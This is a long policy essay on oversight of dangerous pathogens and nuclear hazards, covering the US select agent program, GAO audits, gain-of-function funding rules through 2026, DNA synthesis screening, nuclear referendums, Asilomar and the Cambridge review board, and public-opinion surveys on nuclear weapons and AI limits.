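A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent applies to the CDC or to the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The FBI checks the people who would have access. The laboratory writes security and safety plans and names a "responsible official" who answers for its compliance. If inspectors approve the laboratory after a visit, it gets a registration that lasts up to three years.

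According to GAO, inspectors return before each renewal and at least once in between, and they aim to visit laboratories at the highest safety level every year. They check locks, training records and inventories, and they interview staff. A visit can take one inspector a day or ten inspectors two weeks. In March 2017 the list had 66 agents and toxins, 13 of them in Tier 1, and about half of the registered laboratories could work with Tier 1 agents.

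When inspectors find a violation, they can propose a plan to correct it, or suspend or revoke the registration. They can also refer the case to investigators, who can fine an individual up to $250,000 and a laboratory up to $500,000 for each violation. A criminal conviction can bring five years in prison.

### The accidents of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues in laboratories with weaker protection, believing they had killed the bacteria. A scientist later noticed growth on a plate that had stayed in an incubator longer than planned. The CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees who might have breathed in spores, and none became ill. The following month, the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu, and that staff who knew had taken weeks to tell senior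 officials.

Also that July, workers clearing out a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to keep that virus. The vials belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, and nobody had known about them for decades. Inspectors could not have counted vials that nobody had declared, and international inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear work for the same reason.

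The largest failure came to light in May 2015, when a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample the army had sent as dead. Over 12 years, an army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had mistakenly shipped live bacteria to nearly 200 laboratories around the world, many of which had no reason to take precautions. As with the smallpox, nobody became ill.

Government scientists made these mistakes, and Congress had trusted them with the agents because they were experts. They had relied on methods for killing bacteria that they had not tested well enough. Inspectors missed this because they left each laboratory to prove that its own procedures worked. New rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate these methods.

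### The audit of 2017

GAO had already criticized oversight of high-security laboratories in 2009 as fragmented and dependent on self-policing. After the accidents, members of Congress asked it to review that oversight again. From July 2016 to October 2017, its auditors read inspection data and internal reviews, interviewed representatives of 18 registered laboratories, and held a two-day meeting with 18 outside experts, some from fields such as nuclear and airline safety. They did not choose the laboratories at random, so the interviews give examples of complaints but cannot show how common they were.

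GAO found that the program fell short on all five tests it had used for other rare but serious dangers: whether the overseer is independent, can review what it needs to, has enough expertise, shares information, and can enforce its rules.

The CDC and APHIS ran their own laboratories, which the program had to inspect. To reduce the conflict of interest, they agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories, and from March 2015 the CDC was to lead inspections at every Department of Agriculture laboratory. But APHIS led at least three of those inspections that year. Its officials told the auditors that they had overlooked the change.

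Inspectors also spent much of their time on the wrong things. Some checked that "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. They counted vials, although a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, which could mean that security worked or that nobody would have noticed a theft. The recent accidents were safety failures, but safety received less attention because Congress had created the program to stop terrorists. Officials admitted that it is much easier to inspect locks than to check whether people work carefully.

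The inspectors were short of time. More than a quarter of the CDC's inspection reports in 2016 missed their 30-day target, and one took 224 working days. One laboratory told the auditors it had lost a grant because the program took over a year to approve a change to the laboratory's registration.

The select agent program took enforcement action mostly against laboratories outside the federal government. From 2003 through 2016, it suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. No federal laboratory ever paid a fine. The health department's inspector general reasoned that such a fine would only move money between parts of the government. That is true, but without fines, federal laboratories have one less reason to be careful. After two incidents in 2014, the program did not refer the health department's own laboratories for investigation, although it had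 referred other laboratories for similar failures.

The auditors noted that the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. They also pointed to Great Britain, where an independent agency inspects laboratories. It took on that work after smallpox escaped in 1978 and killed a woman in Birmingham.

However, GAO did not ask Congress to move the American program. Its 11 recommendations covered six measures, most of them directed to both agencies, and GAO says the agencies have now carried out all of them. In December 2017 they adopted a joint procedure to stop each from leading inspections of its own laboratories. An outside review in March 2019 made eight more suggestions about independence. By September 2020 the program had acted on several of these, and had also set up joint training and begun to schedule inspections by risk.

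The auditors wanted the program to identify which laboratory activities were most dangerous. The program instead scores whole laboratories by their size, agents and past violations, a smaller change to scheduling that GAO accepted. The CDC and APHIS still house both the inspectors and some of the laboratories they inspect. Even so, an insulated body changed its practice because an auditor working for Congress found fault with it. The change took about three years, compared with twenty for the Atomic Energy Commission.

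### What the public may know

The accidents also made the program somewhat more open. The CDC published an internal review in October 2015, and the White House ordered two more reviews of the rules. Since June 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program has published annual reports with totals for inspections, losses and releases. The report for 2024 came out in September 2025. In 2016 the program also helped create an online forum where laboratories can discuss problems with one another, which some responsible officials had never had a chance to do before.

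The annual reports do not identify the laboratories that had accidents. Residents of Galveston, Texas, can read about incidents at the high-security laboratory there because it chooses to publish them. People elsewhere have to rely on their local laboratory doing the same or on a journalist reporting them. When auditors asked laboratory staff about this, many thought the program already shared enough with the public. Others wanted more openness, partly because newspapers had described their work on vaccines as "bioterror" research. GAO recommended working out what more to share with registered laboratories. The agencies chose common violations, equipment failures and good practices, and planned to include these in a public report.

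### Two prosecutions

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived in Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had destroyed the vials by accident, then withdrew it and said the agents had misled him. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges, many of them about contracts with drug companies that were unrelated to the vials.

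That December a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the other charges involving plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, three over a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export permit and the rest over money. He served about two years in prison and lost his career. The leaders of the National Academies had warned the attorney general that the case could drive scientists away from research the country needed.

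The second case involved harmless bacteria common in classrooms, not a select agent. In May 2004 Steven Kurtz, an artist who taught at the University at Buffalo, called emergency workers when his wife died of heart failure. They noticed laboratory equipment that he used in art about biotechnology, and federal agents searched his house and seized his work. A grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud because Robert Ferrell, a geneticist in Pittsburgh, had ordered the bacteria for him, for $256, from a supplier that did not sell to artists. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. A judge dismissed the indictment against Kurtz in April 2008.

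The two cases suggest what a frightened government may do with broad powers, although they cannot show how prosecutors usually behave, and both date from years when another attack seemed likely. Many researchers concluded that reporting a missing vial was dangerous, a bad lesson for a program that relies on laboratories to report their own mistakes. A jury and a judge limited the damage, but only after years of legal expense.

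### What the rules cost research

Some laboratories gave up their agents. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, after the anthrax letters, because it did not want to keep guarding it. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, by Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010), examines whether such losses were typical by comparing the number of scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. It uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't a select agent, as a control.

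The results were better than many scientists had feared. After 2002, more people published more papers on both agents, and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few laboratories. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The number of papers per million dollars of American research funding also fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

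Funding for biological defense rose enormously in the same years, which could by itself reduce the number of papers per dollar. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten papers with $1 million. After the attacks it gets $5 million, spends $3 million on a secure building, and publishes 20 papers. Its output per dollar has fallen by more than half, even if it has no new paperwork. The *Klebsiella* comparison cannot correct for this, because *Klebsiella* research had no such boom. Paper counts are also a poor measure of work meant to produce a vaccine. The rules probably did raise costs, since guards, locks and waiting for approvals are expensive, but the study cannot show by how much.

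### Bird flu and the advisory board

The select agent rules govern who may hold a pathogen and how they must guard it, but mostly leave open which experiments are worth the risk. That question became a public dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities in order to study them.

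NIH had paid for both flu projects. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Ten days later, the head of NIH and two colleagues defended the research in the *Washington Post* under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. The experiments resumed a year later, shortly before the government issued new rules for reviewing them (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

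The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The scientists had revised the papers, and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The government had also found no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them, and biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The Dutch government did make Fouchier apply for an export license before he sent his paper abroad, and he applied under protest.

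New information is a good reason for experts to change their minds, but Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favor publication. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, argues in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had compared the risks and benefits before the work began, and that public support from the heads of NIH discouraged other virologists from objecting. He is hardly neutral, but the agency that defended the experiments had funded them, so it also had reason to find them worthwhile.

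### Funding rules from 2014 to 2024

The accidents of 2014 weakened the claim that such viruses would stay in the laboratory. That October, the White House stopped new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This affected about twenty projects, though the White House soon let some resume. The pause lasted until December 2017, after which the health department began to send the riskiest proposals to a special committee.

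The committee met in private and approved new H5N1 experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The public found out from a report in *Science* in February 2019. Critics of the research, such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, objected that taxpayers could not see the reasons for a decision that might affect everyone.

COVID-19 made the dispute national. NIH had supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, where the pandemic began, and some people suspected that a laboratory there had released the virus. Others think the evidence points to infected animals. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the advisory board started discussing reforms in January 2020 but set them aside so that members could work on the pandemic. It proposed broader rules three years later, after the coronavirus had shown that a virus could be disastrous while killing only a small fraction of the people it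 infected.

Joe Biden's White House adopted many of these ideas in May 2024. The policy extended special review to more experiments but, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), was narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it deserved an A minus. He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

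### The order of May 2025 and the ban of 2026

The new rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace them and suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until the replacement was ready. Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health welcomed the aim but called the wording vague.

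Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. NIH meanwhile halted 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A project that only "could potentially" have such an outcome may receive funding after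 an independent panel reviews it.

Scientists must judge for themselves, before applying, whether their work falls under either definition. If an experiment turns out to be forbidden, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize or report it can lose federal funding for up to five years. The line between a substantial risk and a potential one therefore matters to them, but the policy does not say where it lies. Research done only on a computer is mostly exempt, although Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will form a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

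Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention rejected a list for similar reasons, but a tuberculosis researcher cannot be sure whether a general test covers their work.

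*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy's "single, clear standard" will restore public trust. Lipsitch, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks agencies could apply the standard in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from research on infectious disease. But Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, calls the new policy excellent and the 2024 policy weak, and challenges defenders of dangerous gain-of-function work to name a drug or vaccine that came from it.

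According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects cannot resume until the agency issues its own guidance and the review panel exists. NIH gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, which would be mid-November 2026, but one passage of the policy itself allows 180 days, which would be January 2027. A scientist whose project stopped in the summer of 2025 could thus wait a year and a half to learn whether it was forbidden.

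### Orders for DNA

The same executive order called for new rules on synthetic DNA within 90 days. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA online, and someone could use it to build a pathogen without stealing a sample. Many suppliers already voluntarily screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that mandatory screening has an unusual combination of support from both parties and the industry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory, because AI might help more people make biological weapons.

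The White House issued its policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Gronvall warned that the policy does not cover machines already in use. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the policy real progress but doubted that the agency that will enforce it would get enough money.

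A private company or a hobbyist without a federal grant can still buy DNA from a supplier that does no screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap by passing legislation already drafted.

### Correction or disruption

Politicians had good reason to intervene in research on dangerous pathogens. NIH funded the experiments and also helped decide whether they were too risky, and its parent department approved some of them in secret. Scientists outside the government had raised objections for years. White House officials, who answer to an elected president, imposed the 2014 pause after accidents that experts had failed to prevent.

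The 2025 order is harder to defend as a correction. The advisory board had already recommended stricter rules, and the government had adopted many of them. Trump replaced them before anyone could see whether they worked. Lipsitch had wanted tighter control for over a decade, yet he preferred the 2024 version, which suggests that political control did not mainly correct experts who were too lenient.

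Expert advisers can be vague too. When the advisory board made its proposals in 2023, Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* criticized them for not specifying which pathogens and experiments they covered. But researchers could argue over that draft before it became policy, whereas in 2025 the suspension came first. The current administration has since shown that it can consult before setting policy. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed broader laboratory safety rules in draft after six regional listening sessions and gave the public two months to respond.

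Much of the instability comes from the legal form of these rules. The select agent program rests on statutes and formal regulations, and its basic structure has lasted through four presidents since 2002. The gain-of-function rules are conditions that the White House attaches to grants, so a president can rewrite them without Congress or the public comments that a change to the select agent list normally requires. Wolinetz (2024) defended flexible rules before a Senate committee, arguing that science moves faster than policy. But flexible rules can also change because a new administration has taken office.

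Grant conditions also apply only to people who want grants. According to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. Senator Rand Paul has proposed a statute that would let an independent board block federal funding for risky experiments, but Congress has not passed it, and it would not cover privately funded work either.

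## Popular votes, polls and survey experiments

Governments have seldom let voters decide directly on nuclear or biological hazards. Exceptions include national votes in Switzerland and Austria, advisory votes in the United States, and a dispute over genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Pollsters have questioned many more people, but poll answers have no direct consequences for the people who give them.

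### Referendums on weapons and on power plants

| Vote | Question | Subject | Turnout | Yes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1 April 1962 | Ban nuclear weapons on Swiss territory? | Weapons | 55.6% | 34.8% | Binding |
| Switzerland, 26 May 1963 | Require a popular vote before the army gets nuclear weapons? | Weapons | 48.8% | 37.8% | Binding |
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Let the law to open the Zwentendorf reactor take effect? | Power plant | 64.1% | 49.5% | Binding |
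| Switzerland, 18 February 1979 | Make new nuclear plants depend on regional votes? | Power plants | 50% | 49% | Binding |
| Nine US states and many cities, 2 November 1982 | Ask for a US-Soviet freeze on nuclear weapons? | Weapons | About 40% for the whole election | About 60% on average where it passed | None on federal policy |

In the late 1950s the Swiss government was considering nuclear weapons for its army. Opponents collected 72,807 valid signatures for a constitutional ban. Voters rejected the ban by 537,138 to 286,895 (Conseil fédéral, 1962). Only men voted, because Swiss women could not vote nationally until 1971.

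Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, describes the Swiss campaign over a ban on nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that nuclear weapons would make a small country a target. Opponents called the ban premature because they expected small and "clean" bombs to become available soon. Four French- and Italian-speaking cantons voted for the ban, and every German-speaking canton voted against it.

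The Social Democrats, who were divided over the ban, had already collected signatures for a milder proposal, and the country voted on it in 1963. It would have left nuclear weapons legal but required a popular vote before the army got any. According to *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (Bolliger 2010), opponents asked the public to trust its politicians. They said that voters could not decide military questions quickly enough, and that the government could not fully inform them without revealing military secrets. Robert Dahl attributed much the same reasoning to defenders of guardianship. A majority voted to leave the decision with parliament.

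Many of these voters may not have cared much about the procedure. The same four cantons voted yes again, joined only by the city of Basel, and the total yes vote fell. Most supporters of the bomb seem to have voted against a referendum on it, and most opponents for one.

Swiss voters refused to ban nuclear weapons in 1962, but Switzerland never built any. In 1977 it accepted a ban by ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which parliament had approved without a popular vote.

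In a referendum, Austrian voters stopped a completed nuclear reactor from opening. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a page by Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), explains that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called the vote after he failed to win opposition support in parliament for opening the plant. The ballot paper asked whether parliament's law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should take effect, and it named Zwentendorf (Zeinhofer 2020, in *Volksabstimmungen*). The result was 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 in favor, according to Zwentendorf, a website about the plant.

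Before Austria's 1978 referendum, polls had predicted a clear majority for opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but voters rejected it. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, thinks party politics decided the outcome. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost. The opposition People's Party did not ask its supporters to vote yes, although many of them favored nuclear power, and a lot of them stayed at home. Some people who voted no may have been voting against Kreisky, so the result is an uncertain measure of what Austrians thought about reactors.

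That December, parliament unanimously passed an ordinary law against nuclear power plants. A simple majority could have repealed it, but both large parties said they would need another referendum first. Bayer reports that public opinion then moved toward opening the plant. Supporters and opponents each organized a petition in 1980, but neither had any effect (Martinovsky 2012, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*). Kreisky's successor tried and failed to arrange a second referendum in 1985. The Chernobyl accident ended the debate a year later.

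The Austrian ban passed Levinson and Sachs's test for entrenchment during those years because it stayed in force after voters' preferences changed. Its only protection was a promise by politicians to ask voters before changing it.

In 1999 Austria's parliament moved the ban into constitutional law, so repealing it now requires a two-thirds majority in parliament. The Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), a committee report, proposed the move and the addition of a ban on nuclear weapons. The committee argued that the policy had broad public support, so only an equally broad majority should be able to abandon it. It also noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already stopped Austria from having nuclear weapons but, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, did not oblige it to keep them off its territory.

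Austria is a rare case of a democracy formally entrenching a rule on a nuclear hazard, but its voters did not decide on the entrenchment. Martinovsky counts two national referendums in Austria up to 2012, one on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant and one on joining the European Union. In the Zwentendorf referendum, barely half of those voting supported the policy against nuclear power, and dropping that policy now requires the agreement of two-thirds of parliament.

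Swiss voters came close to giving themselves a similar power over reactors in 1979. The proposal would have let people in the affected region decide on new plants. According to Swissvotes, approval would have required a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so not voting would have had the same effect as voting no. At 50 percent turnout, a plant would have needed the support of practically every voter. GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979* records that 49 percent voted for the proposal.

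The proposal for a veto over reactors did much better than the 1963 proposal for a vote on weapons. Women could vote by then, and people may also have cared more about reactors because one could be built near their homes. We cannot assume that people who want a veto over power plants also want one over weapons. A reactor also supplies electricity every day, and voters who reject one give that up. The reactor votes are useful mainly as evidence about procedure.

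Supporters of the nuclear freeze in the United States wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Time's *Despite ballot-box appeal, the antinuke movement is worried* estimated that nearly a third of the American electorate would be able to vote on the proposal in November 1982. *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reported that it passed in eight states, the District of Columbia, and 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60 percent to 40. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*, only Arizona seemed to side with Ronald Reagan, who thought a freeze would leave the country in an inferior position.

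The wording of the nuclear freeze questions probably helped them pass, since a safer world and lower taxes are hard to vote against. Rhode Island's question, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*, asked for a freeze that was "immediate, mutual, and verifiable", and 59 percent voted yes. New Jersey's question, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, added that the money saved should go to human needs and tax reduction. Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* reports that 66 percent voted yes.

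None of these votes could change federal policy. California's measure only required the governor to write a letter to officials in Washington, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Halting of Nuclear Weapon Production Imitative (1982)*. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states, including every state that had voted for the freeze.

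Majorities sometimes want stricter limits than their leaders do, as in the fallout protests of the 1950s. This is evidence against the claim that voters neglect disasters that have not happened. But voting for a nuclear freeze required no sacrifice, and few of its supporters seem to have cared enough to vote against a popular president.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In 1974 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a harmful bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to discuss how the work could resume safely. They recommended taking stricter precautions for riskier experiments and continuing the pause until these were in place.

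Aidinoff and Kaiser point out in *We've Been Here Before* that the participants at Asilomar were almost entirely life scientists, writing rules for their own work. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. In June 1976 the government issued guidelines for researchers with NIH grants, based largely on the Asilomar recommendations.

On the evening of the announcement, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, held a public hearing on such research at Harvard and MIT. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board of residents, none of whom did this kind of research, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

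The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Harvard and MIT researchers explained their proposed research on some evenings, and scientists debated rival safety rules on others. The council had threatened to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on acceptable rules.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with some additions. The city would have its own biohazards committee and inspect laboratories regularly. Experiments in the highest federal risk category would remain forbidden. The board wrote that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". In February the council unanimously adopted an ordinance based on the board's report.

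The two groups reached fairly similar conclusions about safety. The residents heard frightening scenarios for months without panicking, and they did not simply approve what the scientists had proposed. The main difference was consent, since some of the people who would bear the risks in Cambridge made the decision themselves, whereas researchers at Asilomar had made it for their neighbours.

Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the Cambridge process with building the trust that allowed a large biotechnology industry to grow there. That is plausible, since companies like to know the rules before they invest. But the city also had Harvard and MIT, and biotechnology grew in places that held no such hearings.

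Neither group's fears came true. NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years as scientists concluded that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had thought. Cambridge could also amend its ordinance. Entrenching a rule early risks keeping it after such a change in scientific opinion, and these precautions might have lasted longer if changing them had required two-thirds of Congress.

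The Cambridge board is the nearest real example of the citizen panels that Dahl proposed, but it had two advantages that most panels on catastrophic risks would lack. Its members could ask about everything, because none of the research was secret. They also had a good reason to attend all the meetings, because they were deciding about buildings in their own city. City officials chose each member, so a random group might not have done as well.

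### Polls on the atomic secret

In August 1945, soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Gallup asked Americans who should control the secret of making atomic bombs. About 73 percent wanted the United States to keep it, and 14 percent wanted the new United Nations Security Council to control it. Yet in other polls that autumn, most respondents expected other countries to eventually work out how to make the bomb.

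Congress thus had public support when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. But Gallup had asked about sharing the bomb with foreigners, not about what officials could hide from Americans. Someone who wanted to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union could still object to the secret plutonium injections, which pollsters didn't know about.

Pollsters have rarely asked about the Biological Weapons Convention or the select agent list, and most respondents probably wouldn't know what they are.

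### Experiments on using and banning nuclear weapons

Political scientists often describe a nuclear taboo, a belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the benefits. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans hold this belief. They gave about 750 Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians.

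The researchers varied how likely each attack was to work. About 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when both had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half preferred it when the conventional attack had a 45 percent chance. Roughly three-quarters said they would approve if the president had already carried out the nuclear attack. Most people who rejected nuclear weapons in the first case apparently did so because they saw no advantage in using them.

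In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked 780 Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship and the two countries were at war. The president could order an invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Among respondents told that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent preferred it to the invasion, compared with 48 percent of those told it would kill two million. About 59 percent in each group said they would approve of the bombing.

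Respondents cared more about whom the weapon would kill than about what kind of weapon it was. When the alternative to invasion was a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent preferred the raid. A smaller share preferred the nuclear bomb, so respondents had a modest aversion to nuclear weapons in particular.

Many Americans would break the unwritten rule against using nuclear weapons if it saved enough of their own soldiers, which is evidence that a majority will not always protect a rule against catastrophe. Elites may be more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But the players had hours to discuss the consequences with colleagues, while survey respondents answer alone in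 a few minutes.

Respondents' answers also depend on what the survey leads them to consider. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iranian experiment and found less support for the bombing among people they had first asked about the ethics or law of attacking civilians. Sagan and Valentino made people choose between two terrible options, though in a real war there would be others. When they added a diplomatic settlement that would end the war, support for the bomb fell to about 40 percent.

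Americans can want to abolish nuclear weapons and still be willing to use them. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons asked 1,219 Americans about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. About 65 percent of those who saw no arguments supported it. Others first read the US government's objections, for example that the treaty would harm American security or had no way to verify disarmament. Some read that other people opposed it. Both kinds of message reduced support, and the government's arguments on security and verification reduced it most.

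The same researchers found about 75 percent support for the treaty in a survey of 1,333 people in Japan, and arguments against it lowered support there too. So large polling majorities for a ban partly reflect that few people have heard the case against it. The government's message might be correct, and people who changed their minds may have learned something. But a campaign for an actual ban would also include replies from its supporters, which this experiment did not.

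### Whether people accept decisions they dislike

Psychologists have long found that people are more willing to accept the results of a procedure they consider fair. If this effect is strong, a government could win public legitimacy for strict limits by consulting people properly.

In *Which decision-making arrangements generate the strongest legitimacy beliefs?* (2012), the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues ran experiments in which secondary-school classes made real group decisions. They randomly assigned the procedure, so that some students voted themselves and others had somebody else decide for them. Students considered the decision more legitimate when they had personally taken part.

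Their later article, *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), was less encouraging. It combined many experiments, some with fictional decisions and some with real ones. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but liking the outcome mattered far more. People who got what they wanted also tended to judge the procedure fairer. Survey answers about whether a past decision was fair may therefore mostly reflect whether respondents got the outcome they wanted.

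In *Conditional legitimacy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2019), Norwegian researchers asked respondents about possible referendums on joining the European Union. Respondents were more inclined to say politicians should follow the result if turnout was high, the majority was large, and they agreed with the outcome.

The Zwentendorf vote suggests that procedures can still matter a great deal. Supporters of the reactor lost by fewer than 30,000 votes, after the country had paid for it, and their leaders accepted the result. Political parties have a reason to accept such losses, because they expect to need their opponents to respect votes they win later. Experiments in which strangers spend an hour in a classroom deciding about a small sum of money leave out that incentive.

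The experiments still weaken any claim that the public has accepted a rule because it was made through a proper procedure. Public acceptance of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is not evidence that people respect how it was made, because hardly anyone wants what it forbids.

### Surveys on AI limits

Polls in the United States and Britain have found large majorities in favor of stricter rules on AI. Their wording and sponsors differ, so the table lists both for each poll.

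| Survey and sponsor | People asked | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, published April 2025 | 5,410 US adults | Whether they worry more that government regulation of AI will go too far or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% yes |
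| YouGov, for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favor |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for limits on advanced AI, but Gallup's and Pew's figures point in the same direction as theirs. However, the Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it on a condition. The second group might support building it next year if they believed a company's safety tests. "Smarter than humans" is also vague, so people who agree on a ban may be thinking of different machines.

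Gallup at least mentioned a drawback, slower development, but did not ask how much people would give up. Someone who would wait an extra year for a better chatbot might not wait that long for a cancer drug. The American votes on the nuclear freeze had the same weakness, and the experiments on the nuclear ban treaty suggest that support would fall once opponents started to campaign.

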